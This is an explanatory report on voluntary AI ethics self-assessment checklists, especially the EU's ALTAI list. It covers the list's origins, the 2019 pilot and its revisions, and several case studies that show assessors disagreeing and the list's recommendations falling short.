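# What happened when companies used voluntary AI ethics assessment checklists

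## What voluntary AI assessment checklists are and what they are meant to do

A voluntary AI assessment checklist is a list of questions that an organisation uses to review the ethics and safety of one of its own AI systems. A hospital that plans to let software rank patients by urgency might ask who checks the ranking, whether it is as accurate for women as for men, and what staff should do when the software fails. This kind of review is a voluntary self-assessment, meaning that no law requires it and no outsider checks it. Public bodies, companies and researchers have written many of these lists since 2018. The best known is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which a group of experts advising the European Commission published in July 2020.

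### From principles to questions

The checklists followed a wave of documents that mostly did no more than state ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 of these documents and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning not doing harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

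Despite the agreement in those counts, Jobin and colleagues found wide differences over what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to carry them out. On transparency, for example, some issuers wanted companies to publish source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data or what a system's limits were.

An engineer could do little with a principle such as "fairness" without knowing which groups of people to compare and how big a difference between them is too big. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) argued that the field had settled much of what AI ethics requires and now needed to work out how to put it into practice. It cited a survey in which 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources to help them with ethical questions. It also pointed out that the principles had no legal force, so a company could swap one set for another whenever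 that was convenient.

Researchers and companies responded with tools such as design playbooks, templates for describing training data, software that tests a finished model for bias, and checklists. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, place these tools between the principles, which are too abstract to apply directly, and mathematical measures of things like fairness, which take considerable expertise to use. A checklist is probably the easiest of these tools to try, because it requires people who know the answers but no access to code.

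### The EU expert group and its list

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to advise on its AI strategy and draft ethics guidelines. Its 52 members were chosen from nearly 500 applicants and represented academia, business and civil society, according to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Some worked for companies such as Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and BMW, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The group also included several philosophers, among them Luciano Floridi, a co-author of *From What to How*. Some industry members were thus helping to write a list that their employers might later fill in.

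The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2018, already had a chapter on assessing trustworthy AI. The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented the final Guidelines on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, set out seven requirements that a system should meet, and include a first version of the assessment list in the third chapter. The group revised the list after a pilot in the second half of 2019 and published it on 17 July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*. The European Commission says the seven requirements guided its later steps towards legislation, which led to the EU's AI Act.

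The table sets out the seven requirements, each with one question in the group's own wording.

| Requirement | What it covers | A question from ALTAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make their own informed decisions, and someone can oversee the system and stop it | "Did you take measures to mitigate the risk of manipulation?" |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system works reliably, withstands attack and has a fallback plan | "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" |
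| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who can see it | "Did you consider the impact of the AI system on the right to privacy …?" |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with an AI system | "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it | "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?" |
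| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on the environment, on work and on democracy | "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress | "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" |

Robustness and safety has the most questions of any requirement, followed by fairness, according to a review of the tool by Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*. The questions also differ in how much work a team must do to answer "yes" honestly. A team can truthfully say it considered privacy after a ten-minute discussion, but it can claim to have done red-teaming or pentesting only if someone deliberately attacked the system to find its weaknesses.

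The High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted organisations to identify the risks a system might create and decide what to do about them. It hoped the questions would prompt "thoughtful reflection" and, over time, build a culture in which staff cared about these risks. It also wanted European firms to win business because people could trust their AI, an aim it called "responsible competitiveness". Organisations could add questions or leave some out to suit their sector.

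### How a checklist differs from a law, a certificate, an audit and a test

A law creates duties, usually backed by penalties, whereas a company can ignore ALTAI without consequence. Some of ALTAI's questions concern existing legal duties. For instance, its section on data has an item on data protection impact assessments. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires these for high-risk processing of personal data, whether or not a company uses the checklist.

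Unlike a certificate, an ALTAI assessment carries no guarantee that the system meets the seven requirements, as the High-Level Expert Group on AI expressly states. Companies also couldn't easily advertise a good result when the list came out, because there was no self-certification scheme to signal adherence, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted at the time. In the online version, the answers and recommendations stay confidential to the user, according to the group's *How to complete ALTAI*.

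ALTAI's glossary defines an audit as "an independent examination of some required properties of an entity". Staff who judge their own employer's product are not independent, however conscientious they are, so their assessment is not an audit by this definition.

A technical test measures how a system behaves. For example, an engineer might test a hiring program for bias by running it on matched applications from men and women and comparing the scores. *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024), from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, points companies to a process checklist for reviewing their practices and to separate software for testing a model's fairness, explainability and robustness. A "yes" on a checklist may mean that such a test took place, but it does not include the result.

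Many other tools work like ALTAI. The Singapore regulators IMDA and PDPC developed the *Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organizations* with the World Economic Forum to help companies compare their practices with the country's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which is also voluntary and groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires product teams to complete an internal assessment of a system's intended uses, the people it affects and the harm it could do. An assessment can therefore be voluntary for a company but mandatory for its employees, who may have to complete a form that no law requires of their employer. The leading AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, which deal with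 catastrophic risks, also began as voluntary company policies.

Organisations also build their own checklists from the public ones. AI Singapore, a national AI programme, has a checklist for its project teams that draws on the Singapore guide, according to PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026), a training framework, includes an ethics checklist structured around ALTAI's seven requirements. This borrowing makes the influence of any one list hard to measure, because a company that has adapted ALTAI into its own checklist may not consider itself an ALTAI user.

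### The chain from adoption to reduced harm

A checklist changes nothing by itself. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and places women below equally qualified men. For a checklist to help those women, five things have to happen in sequence.

1. **A company adopts the checklist.** The vendor has to decide to use it, and to use it on this product and not just on a harmless one.
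2. **Informed people answer it accurately.** Somebody must know whether anyone ever compared the rankings of men and women, and must be willing to write "no" if nobody did.
3. **The answers reach someone with power to act.** That might be a manager who can delay the release or pay for better training data.
4. **The product changes.** Engineers correct the software, or the company withdraws it.
5. **The change reduces harm.** The new version has to treat women fairly when real employers use it, and must not simply move the error onto older applicants.

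A checklist brings its benefit only if all five steps succeed. In a hypothetical case where each step has an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real steps are not independent, since a company keen enough to adopt a checklist is probably also more likely to act on the answers. That improves the odds, but it makes the checklist's own contribution harder to judge, because such a company might have fixed the software anyway.

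*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* warns of a "tick-box" approach in which practitioners believe that finishing the questions guarantees that the system meets the ethical requirement, so they stop once they have filled in the form. *Ethics as a service* (2021) notes that many tools diagnose problems without prescribing solutions, so a team can learn that it has a problem and still not know what to do about it.

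The chain can also be shorter. In a three-person start-up, the engineer who answers the questions may also decide what to sell. The culture that the AI HLEG hoped for would not need much paperwork either. A developer who has once had to answer questions about bias might check for it unprompted in her next project. Even then, the product has to change in a way that leaves people better off.

### Usability, effectiveness, decoupling and ethics washing

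Usability is how easily people can apply a tool, and effectiveness is how far using it causes the intended change in practice or outcomes. A team might complete a one-page form about bias in twenty minutes and praise its clear wording. That form is usable, but it had no effect if the team would have released exactly the same software without it. The team's praise doesn't show whether that is the case. To find out, a researcher would need a comparison, for example between similar teams with and without the form, and some measure of what each team released.

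Berman and colleagues give the example of a template for documenting datasets, which is partly meant to prevent misuse of the data. The template is effective at a company to the extent that using it there reduces misuse, and a template that works at one company may not work at another. They add that many goals have no agreed measure, partly because people disagree about what words like "fairness" should mean. Effectiveness does depend on ease of use, since a form too confusing to finish is unlikely to improve a product.

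Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its staff do. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977 in *Institutionalized Organizations*. It can arise without intent to deceive. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) lists unclear roles, poor resources and misaligned incentives among its causes.

Ethics washing is the use of ethical statements or procedures to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without changing conduct to match. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes it as a strategy technology companies use to protect their autonomy and profits. A company that boasted to lawmakers about its completed checklist while ignoring the answers would be ethics washing. If a company's managers instead meant to act on the answers but never found the time, the company would show only decoupling.

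## The 2019 EU pilot: who tested the list, what they said and what was revised

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the first version of its list in April 2019 as a draft for organisations to try out. The draft had 131 questions under the seven requirements, according to *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht, 2020). The European Commission ran a pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019 to collect comments on it, and the group then rewrote the list. The pilot is good evidence on whether people found the questions clear and manageable, but much weaker evidence on whether answering them helped anyone.

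### How the pilot worked

The Commission opened the pilot in Brussels at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance, its forum for discussing AI policy with outsiders. Organisations registered online and received a link to a survey that covered the whole list, according to the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* (2019). Technical and non-technical respondents had separate questionnaires. That was sensible, because the engineer who knows how a team tested its model often doesn't know how the firm handles complaints.

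Organisations could also volunteer for an in-depth interview. The High-Level Expert Group on AI reports fifty interviews, all with "selected companies". The group wanted to identify the difficulties of applying the list that were specific to each field. The remaining channel was the AI Alliance forum, where practitioners could share good practice and written feedback.

Participants knew that their feedback could affect more than the wording of a voluntary list. The Commission's launch statement, preserved in AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), promised that the feedback would also influence what the next Commission did about AI. A company therefore had a reason to object even to a question it could easily answer, if it expected that question to become a legal duty.

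### How many took part

Four different totals for the pilot have been published. The earliest comes from that launch statement and the next from the European Commission's October progress report. *Is your AI trustworthy?*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, gave a third a few days before the pilot closed, and the Commission's White Paper on AI gave the last in February 2020.

| When | Number | What it counts | What it leaves open |
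|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Over 300 organisations | Expressions of interest since April | Whether any of them went on to use the list |
| Early October 2019 | Over 100 | Questionnaires submitted | How many more arrived by December |
| Late November 2019 | Over 450 stakeholders | Registrations | How many registrants sent anything in |
| February 2020 | Over 350 organisations | Organisations that gave feedback | How many had applied the list to a real AI system |

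Only the October figure is clearly a count of completed questionnaires, and it was taken about three months into a five-month pilot. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a final count. If all 350 participants came from the 450 who registered, roughly one registrant in five dropped out.

The White Paper makes the strongest claim, that over 350 organisations "have tested this assessment list and sent feedback". The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes a process that "involved" more than 350 stakeholders. This second wording is probably safer to rely on, because a trade association can comment on the list but usually has no AI system of its own to test. Allied for Startups (2019), for example, consulted 46 member associations and then sent the expert group a letter with useful feedback, but the letter gave an opinion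 on the list, not the results of a trial.

Little is publicly known about the participants. Scantamburlo and colleagues, who took part in the piloting, report that the fifty interviewed companies came from different sectors and European countries. One of them was apparently 2021.AI, a company that sells AI governance products, according to its founder's post about the finished list (Munck (2020), in *The EU takes on Trustworthy AI with ALTAI*). Such a company gains if others start assessing their AI systems, so its view of the list may not be typical. Participation was voluntary, and the trade body DIGITALEUROPE, whose director-general had helped to write the expert group's policy recommendations, urged companies to sign up.

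### What participants objected to

The written comments are the fullest public record of what people thought. One of the most thorough, *General Remarks Concerning the Assessment List*, came from Kleczewski and Strowel, two legal scholars at CRIDES, a research centre at the Belgian university UCLouvain. They argued that the expert group had tried to do two jobs with one document. They thought the list was too detailed to be a general foundation for every kind of AI, and doubted that it added much in that role to the more than 80 existing sets of AI ethics guidelines. They also thought it wasn't detailed enough for assessing a particular system. They proposed splitting it into a list of one or two pages for managers deciding whether to build or buy a system, and a leaflet for the staff who carried out the assessment, explaining the terms and giving guidance for their sector.

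They also complained that the questions did not follow the course of a project. A firm that develops hiring software faces different issues from an employer that buys it, yet both would work through the same list. Kleczewski and Strowel cared most about an organisation's decision whether to deploy a system, because the system has not yet affected anybody then. They wanted the list to help organisations recognise when it was best not to use AI at all.

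Allied for Startups pointed out that in many start-ups the founder is also the compliance officer and the head of personnel, and may not have deep expertise in any of these roles. The association thought start-ups would use the list widely only if it made trustworthy AI cheaper to build. It asked the group to cut questions about good product design in general, arrange the rest by stage of product development, and make the answers lead to recommendations an entrepreneur could act on.

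The association said four questions needed more explanation. One was about possible risks to the environment or to animals. Another was about whether the company had made sure its system signalled that it had "no capacities of 'understanding' and 'feeling'". A four-person firm selling invoice-sorting software might reasonably not see how either question applied to its product.

Kleczewski and Strowel worried about small teams too, and proposed one essential question per topic, worded so that anyone could answer it. They also wanted a list of common biases, because the people assessing a system may be the ones who built a bias into it and are unlikely to find it without knowing what to look for.

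Their last objection was that many of the yes-or-no questions depended on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". If a company has a complaints procedure, somebody there has already decided that it is suitable, and the same person will quite likely fill in that part of the form. Kleczewski and Strowel suggested that companies should also track how their procedures were used and record when those procedures failed. This would take more work than ticking "yes", but later readers could check the records.

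The fifty interviews seem to have led to a similar conclusion. Scantamburlo and colleagues mainly concluded from them that organisations needed practical resources, such as tools, procedures and methods, to meet the seven requirements.

A task force at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, reviewed the list's questions in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin, 2020). Its criteria included whether a question referred to existing law, suited systems with different levels of risk, was feasible for small firms and was likely to create obstacles for industry. The task force also checked whether the list distinguished attacks on AI from ordinary cyberattacks. One contributor, the digital rights group Homo Digitalis, says it worked on the evaluation to strengthen the protection of human rights.

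### The dispute over explainability

The 2019 list included questions on explainability, which means being able to give reasons for an AI system's decision, such as why it turned down a particular loan application. Some people in industry wanted these questions removed. Chivot's *Initial Lessons Learned From Piloting the EU’s AI Ethics Assessment List*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, summarised their objections and called on the expert group to delete all the explainability questions.

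Chivot argued that many developers couldn't meet a general requirement to explain deep learning systems, because the methods for doing so were still at the research stage. The requirement, in Chivot's view, would also discourage the use of some highly accurate algorithms that are hard to explain, and would hold software to a higher standard than people, whose own decision-making nobody fully understands. Chivot preferred "algorithmic accountability", meaning that an operator has enough controls to verify that a system works as intended and to find and correct harmful results.

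The point about accuracy has some force, since patients may well be better off with an opaque system if it detects more tumours than an explainable one. But the quotations Chivot relied on do not support deleting the questions. The Belgian association AI4Belgium had written that "full explainability" could be a challenge, and the Developers Alliance, a lobby group for software companies, that "complete explanations" were impossible. A bank that cannot fully explain its model may still be able to tell an applicant that existing debts counted heavily against her. The comparison with people is also weaker than it seems, because a bank can at least ask a loan officer for reasons and challenge them. Because the list is voluntary, a developer who cannot explain a system is free to answer "no". The objection makes more sense as a warning about future law, which Chivot expected might be based on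 the list.

Industry views on this differed. Allied for Startups said the list should concentrate on AI-specific subjects such as explainability and bias in data.

The expert group kept the subsection. The 2020 version has two questions, on whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users and whether it regularly surveys them to see if they understand. The group concedes in its introduction to these questions that an explanation "is not always possible". Other measures may then be needed, such as keeping records that let someone trace a decision or making the system open to audit. How much explanation is necessary depends on how serious a mistake would be. This passage comes fairly close to the accountability that Chivot proposed, but the pilot probably did not prompt it, because the Guidelines of April 2019 already contained almost the same text.

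Chivot also warned that transparency rules might force companies to reveal their source code. The 2020 list has no question about publishing code, and the group added that a system can be open to audit without its owner disclosing business models or intellectual property.

### What changed in the 2020 list

The Commission had promised a revised list for early 2020, and the group published it on 17 July. Neither body appears to have published the survey results or a report on the interviews. The nearest thing is a short summary on the ALTAI website, which groups the problems by how practical the list was to use, what it asked, how it was organised and how it fitted with existing rules and good practice. The summary gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many respondents found the list too long, or whether start-ups and large companies disagreed.

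The White Paper reports one "key result" of the feedback: in many sectors, existing law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This finding concerns gaps in the law, not how well the checklist worked, and the Commission used it to argue for new rules.

The summary on the website also lists nine improvements, including a shorter list, clearer questions, consistent wording and fewer overlaps. The next table compares the main complaints with the list the group published.

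| Complaint | What the 2020 list has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many questions | Jumps between questions, so that users can skip some | Partly |
| Unclear terms | A glossary, and explanatory notes in the online version | Largely |
| Vague words such as "appropriate" | Fewer of them, according to the group | Partly |
| Confusing overlap with the law | A note that some data protection measures are mandatory | Partly |
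| Fundamental rights filed under "human agency" | A separate assessment to do before starting the list | Yes |
| No order by project stage | The same seven requirements as headings | No |
| No short version for managers | One list for a mixed team that includes management | No |
| Explainability questions | Two questions, with the caveat about "blackboxes" | No |

The 2020 list has about as many questions as the 131 in the pilot version, so the claim that it became shorter needs some qualification. Counting both main questions and follow-ups, its first six requirements contain about 115 questions. The preliminary assessment of fundamental rights adds another dozen, and the questions on accountability are additional. The new list reduces work mainly by letting teams skip questions. A team whose system uses no personal data, for instance, can skip some of the privacy questions, but a team that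 has to answer everything saves little work.

The 2020 list also still contains vague wording, such as "adequate logging practices", "appropriate training material" and a "proper procedure" for results in which the system has low confidence. One question lists data protection measures, "some of which are mandatory" under the GDPR, but doesn't mark which ones, so a start-up founder would still need a lawyer to find out.

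Some questions improved. Plainer questions, such as whether the system simulates social interaction and whether users know they are dealing with an AI system, replaced the one about whether the system signals that it lacks understanding and feeling. The effect of AI on jobs and skills gained its own heading. The robustness section covers three kinds of attack specific to machine learning: tampering with training data, tricking a model into a wrong classification, and working out a model's inner parameters from outside. These fit the concern of the think tank's task force, although the expert group did not say which comment led to which change.

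The proposals most useful to a busy company had the least success. A two-page version for managers might have reached people who would never open the full document, and ordering the questions by project stage would have shown each team which ones to ask when. Researchers at Umeå University wrote an abbreviated list in 2021. It was used to assess 41 projects in an EU-funded programme (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021, *Ethical Observatory Report*), which suggests that there was still demand for a shorter version.

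### The pilot as evidence

The pilot was a reasonable way to improve a questionnaire. If volunteers found a question confusing, less willing people probably would too. Legal scholars and a start-up association both asked for the list to be ordered by project stage, and agreement between such different groups is useful evidence even without a representative sample.

The pilot is much weaker evidence of how companies in general would respond. Companies that thought ethics checklists were a waste of time had little reason to register, unlike those that wanted to influence future law. More volunteers would not have removed this selection effect. After the pilot, Cortés and Scantamburlo's team invited seven companies to answer a few questions about responsible AI, and only three did, which is a small sign of how quickly interest could fade.

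The public record contains no measurements of how the pilot affected participants' products. The questionnaires and interviews dealt with the list and the difficulty of applying it. Nobody reported how many participants discovered a fault in their system by answering the questions, how many fixed one, or whether the system treated anyone better a year later. Cortés and Scantamburlo were both involved in the pilot, and their follow-up work included applying the finished list to a Dutch bank's loan system. Their account of that work mentions no return visit to the fifty companies. Participants also had little incentive to volunteer such information. Kleczewski and Strowel predicted in 2019 that companies would not publish their assessments, because admitting doubts about a system would mean admitting that they had known of a risk and accepted it.

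The Commission would have needed both a follow-up survey and a comparison group to tell whether the list changed what participants did, because some of them would have started testing for bias anyway, prompted by press coverage, a customer's demands or the GDPR.

The Commission could easily have estimated the list's effect by drawing lots among the more than 450 organisations that had registered, asking half to apply the list in June and the other half to wait until December. If 40% of the first group and 35% of the second had added bias tests by December, the best estimate of the effect would have been five percentage points, not 40. But with about 225 organisations in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, and the trial could have reliably detected only an effect of about 13 points or more. It would also have covered only volunteers and only the first version of the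 list, which the expert group was about to replace.

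## How a team completes the EU list, and how far the answers can be trusted

The finished list exists as a document and as a public website, which researchers at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork built. The website turns a team's answers into a diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements. One way to check whether these scores are a real measurement is to have several people assess the same product separately. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud did this in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, published in September 2026, with a product recommender on a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. The three researchers and the company that runs the marketplace each completed ALTAI for the recommender, and their scores were far apart.

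### Choosing the system and the team

Before a team answers the list's questions, the High-Level Expert Group on AI tells organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment to check whether the system could discriminate, harm children, misuse personal data or restrict freedom of expression and assembly. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that private companies rarely do this kind of assessment and that the website's scores do not include the result, so skipping it does not change the diagram a company gets.

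Next, someone has to decide what counts as "the system". The Norwegian platform used AI in several places, including its search function and a feature that helped sellers describe an item from a photo. Tokas and colleagues drew a customer journey, a map of each step a buyer takes, from searching and sending a purchase request to paying and tracking the parcel. They marked the steps where AI played a part and chose to assess the product recommender. The company had bought this component ready-made. It used data such as browsing behaviour, past purchases and demographic characteristics to decide which goods to show each user.

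A narrow boundary like this makes the job manageable, but it also affects the answers. An assessment of the recommender would miss a fault in the photo feature. Some questions are also hard to answer about one part of a website. The platform as a whole may well affect the environment, since people who buy used goods may buy fewer new ones, but it is hard to say how much of that effect is due to the recommender.

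The High-Level Expert Group on AI suggests that the team include developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers or compliance officers, and managers, with outside help for questions that none of them can answer. In Norway, the researchers had expertise in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. Two employees, one in senior management and one in a senior technical role, completed the company's assessment together.

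Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, studied three European pilots of health technology for older people, such as a smart mirror linked to a fall sensor. In each pilot, the leader alone completed the tool for the whole team. That is quick, but a project leader may not know how the engineers tested the fall sensor or how a patient's family would complain about it.

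### From answers to a diagram

The website's questions come in three colours. White questions are for describing the system, answers to blue questions feed into the recommendations, and the organisation rates its own compliance in the red questions. According to Rajamäki and colleagues, the ratings run from 0 ("non-existing") through 2 ("almost adequate") to 4 ("fully adequate").

The answers therefore mix fact and opinion, since one engineer may choose "adequate" where another would choose "almost adequate". The Norwegian researchers tried to reduce such differences in advance. As a trial run, each completed the section on human agency and oversight and noted anything unclear. They discussed their notes before starting the full assessment separately.

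At the end, the website produces a list of recommendations and a radar diagram with an axis for each requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on AI offers no guarantee for these results and rejects liability for any loss that comes from relying on them. It says the diagram reflects the organisation's own assessment and is meant solely to help find areas for improvement. Only the user can see the results, so a company can publish a flattering diagram and keep a poor one to itself.

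Nobody has published how each answer contributes to the scores, as both Radclyffe and colleagues and Rajamäki and colleagues complain. The tool's recommendations also don't always match its scores. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a mixed business and technical team described its assessment of a factory AI system. Its two lowest scores were for human agency and societal well-being, yet the tool made no recommendations on either. In the health pilots, robustness and safety had the worst result overall, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations about it.

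The red ratings may determine the scores and the blue answers the advice, so a team could rate itself poorly and still get no advice. This is a guess based on the colours. Rajamäki and colleagues also report that a high score goes with a large number of recommendations, which is confusing because most people looking at the diagram would expect the opposite.

### One product, four sets of scores

The table gives the approximate Norwegian scores that Tokas and colleagues describe in their text. For Analyst 2, "around 3" is the general level of most scores. A dash marks a score that appears only in the paper's diagram.

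| Requirement | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Low to middling | Around 3 | – | 1.0–1.5 |
| Robustness and safety | Low to middling | 1.5 | Low | 1.0–1.5 |
| Privacy and data governance | Moderate | Around 3 | – | 4 |
| Transparency | 0 | Around 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fairness | 0 | Around 3 | Below 1 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Low to middling | Around 3 | 3.5–4.0 | 1.0–1.5 |
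| Accountability | Low to middling | Around 3 | 3 | 1.0–1.5 |

Transparency shows the widest gap, with scores of 0, 3, 3 and 4. The average is 2.5, which suggests a middling product, but it would be the same if all four assessors had chosen 2.5. It hides the fact that one assessor gave the lowest possible score and another gave a high one. That disagreement is a reason for the company to go back and find out what each assessor had in mind.

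The company's scores probably differ from the outside analysts' more because it knows more than because it flatters itself. It knows what it tells users and how it handles their data, while an outsider has to work this out from the website. Its high scores for privacy and transparency are consistent with self-flattery, but it gave itself only 1.0 to 1.5 for accountability, where two of the analysts gave it about 3. It also scored itself lower than they did on societal well-being.

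All four assessors gave the recommender a fairly low score for robustness and safety. Their agreement is less informative than it looks, because none of them had seen any security test results, and they may all have marked it down for that missing information.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different assessors agree when they rate the same system with the same tool. Tokas and colleagues conclude that it was low in their study, where a shared tool, an agreed boundary and a practice round were not enough to produce similar scores. The study covers only one product and four assessments, so it can't show how much assessors would typically disagree.

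### Why the assessors disagreed

Much of the trouble came from missing documents. The analysts had no full description of the recommender's architecture, no information about its training data, and no test results for its accuracy, bias or security. The company couldn't fill all these gaps either. Its technical lead said, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The researchers did not ask the supplier for its private documents because they wanted to test ALTAI under the conditions AI buyers usually face.

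The missing information mattered a lot for fairness. A recommender can keep promoting goods that are already popular, or use demographic data in ways that disadvantage some users. Without test results, the analysts could judge only what they saw on the website and the company's controls around it. One person might reasonably give a zero because there is no evidence that the system is fair, while another might give a higher score because they saw nothing wrong.

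The tool also has no "don't know" option, so the analysts had to guess. A zero can therefore mean that an analyst looked for a safeguard and found none, or that she didn't know whether there was one. Tokas and colleagues are unsure how to read Analyst 1's low scores, which may reflect great uncertainty or a poor opinion of the product.

As Kleczewski and Strowel had complained during the pilot, developers and buyers get the same questions, many of which are written as if the person answering built the system. Software developers, product owners and lawyers also get the same questions, without industry-specific examples. The analysts found several of the questions hard to interpret.

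People who share a concern may record it under different requirements. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* reports that participants in early training sessions had difficulty matching an ethical issue to one of the seven requirements. Profiling employees' behaviour, for instance, could count as a problem of privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, depending partly on the evaluator's judgement. Two assessors with the same worry about a recommender's use of personal data could therefore lower the scores for different requirements.

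Some disagreements would remain even with better documents. Someone with the right test results can check how well a system withstands an attack. But suppose a recommender shows more power tools to men and more children's clothes to women because each group clicks on them more often. Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this is fair. Tokas and colleagues say assessors should write such value judgments down, since more information will not eliminate them.

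Their study doesn't show how much of the spread came from each cause. Having the same analysts score the product again with the supplier's documents would have been a good start, although their first answers might have influenced their second.

### Whether the exercise was worth the effort

The researchers asked the company nine follow-up questions and published the answers to two. They asked whether the analysis had been useful for evaluating the recommender's quality and functionality, and whether it would affect the future service. The company answered, "Very little useful." It felt the list's questions were aimed at firms that develop their own algorithms or build their core product on AI. Asked how to improve the method, it said only that the list was very thorough and should therefore be comprehensive.

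Tokas and colleagues were more positive. They found that the process gave them a shared understanding of the requirements, revealed concerns and helped people from different disciplines talk to each other. They also read the company's remark about the list's thoroughness as a sign that it encourages broad reflection. That reading is rather generous, because a list can be thorough without making anyone think. The researchers' own experience is better evidence, but they study trustworthy AI, so they had more reason than a busy company to enjoy a long discussion about it.

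The recommendations were a weak point. The company received one to "Inform users as soon as possible if some new threats are detected", which is sensible but would apply to almost any software. Another stock recommendation is to provide a "stop button", but it is hard to know what that would mean for product suggestions in an online shop. The tool also doesn't show which answer led to which recommendation, so a team can't easily tell what to do first.

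Users in the health pilots had similar complaints. They found the tool easy to use, but Rajamäki and colleagues call its recommendations "extensive, repeated, and difficult to understand and use". The three pilots received 43 recommendations on fairness alone. All three also received a recommendation to enter contests for AI solutions to environmental problems, which had little relevance to a team trying to detect falls at home. The researchers eventually wrote a simpler list of their own.

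Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, came to a similar view after guiding several AI teams through assessments. They argue that advice such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" won't help a team devise a concrete remedy. They prefer to use ALTAI's questions to start a discussion, then add a map of everyone the system affects, a map of where its data comes from and goes, and a table of risks.

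The table of risks is probably the most useful of these additions. For a facial recognition system, one entry was the risk that people could not avoid being identified. The team rated its likelihood at 5 out of 5 and its impact at 4 out of 5, named the people affected, and proposed separate entrances for those who wanted conventional access, which a building manager can act on. However, Gavornik and colleagues offer the table as a lesson from experience and did not compare teams that used it with teams that didn't.

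The ICT49 Trustworthy AI Working Group has also tried to adapt the list. Its *ALTAI assessment tailoring approach* adds explanations, tools and practical examples from six EU projects. The group wrote it because small firms, and even some big ones, found ALTAI hard to apply to their own sector. Participants in the pilot had asked for this kind of guidance in 2019.

### Earlier trials

Researchers had already run into some of these problems soon after the list came out. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues applied it to SMIRK, a driver-assistance system that brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian ahead. SMIRK was a real research prototype, but its supplier, "Company X", was fictitious. Two of the eight researchers drafted the assessment, two more revised it, focusing on ethics, and the other four checked it from an industrial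 point of view.

They found most of the list applicable, especially the questions on robustness and safety. Many of those questions overlapped with safety standards that the car industry already uses. They set aside questions about direct interaction with users because SMIRK communicates with the rest of the car, not the driver. They also left accessibility to the car manufacturer and skipped the whole section on societal and environmental well-being, which they considered too broad for a supplier.

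Company X is imaginary, so the trial shows how a conscientious supplier could answer the questions, but not how any real supplier has answered them. Borg and colleagues gave the company a data protection officer, fairness training for all staff and bias testing for its model. The researchers also worked towards one agreed assessment, so the trial does not measure how much separate assessors would have differed.

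Borg and colleagues assessed SMIRK from the supplier's position and left some questions to the customer, while the Norwegian company was a customer for its recommender and found that many questions were for the supplier. If a supplier and its customer each leave the same question to the other, it can go unanswered even though both assessments are honest. For example, a car manufacturer might assume that its supplier had tested the system on pedestrians in wheelchairs, while the supplier waited for the manufacturer to ask for such a test.

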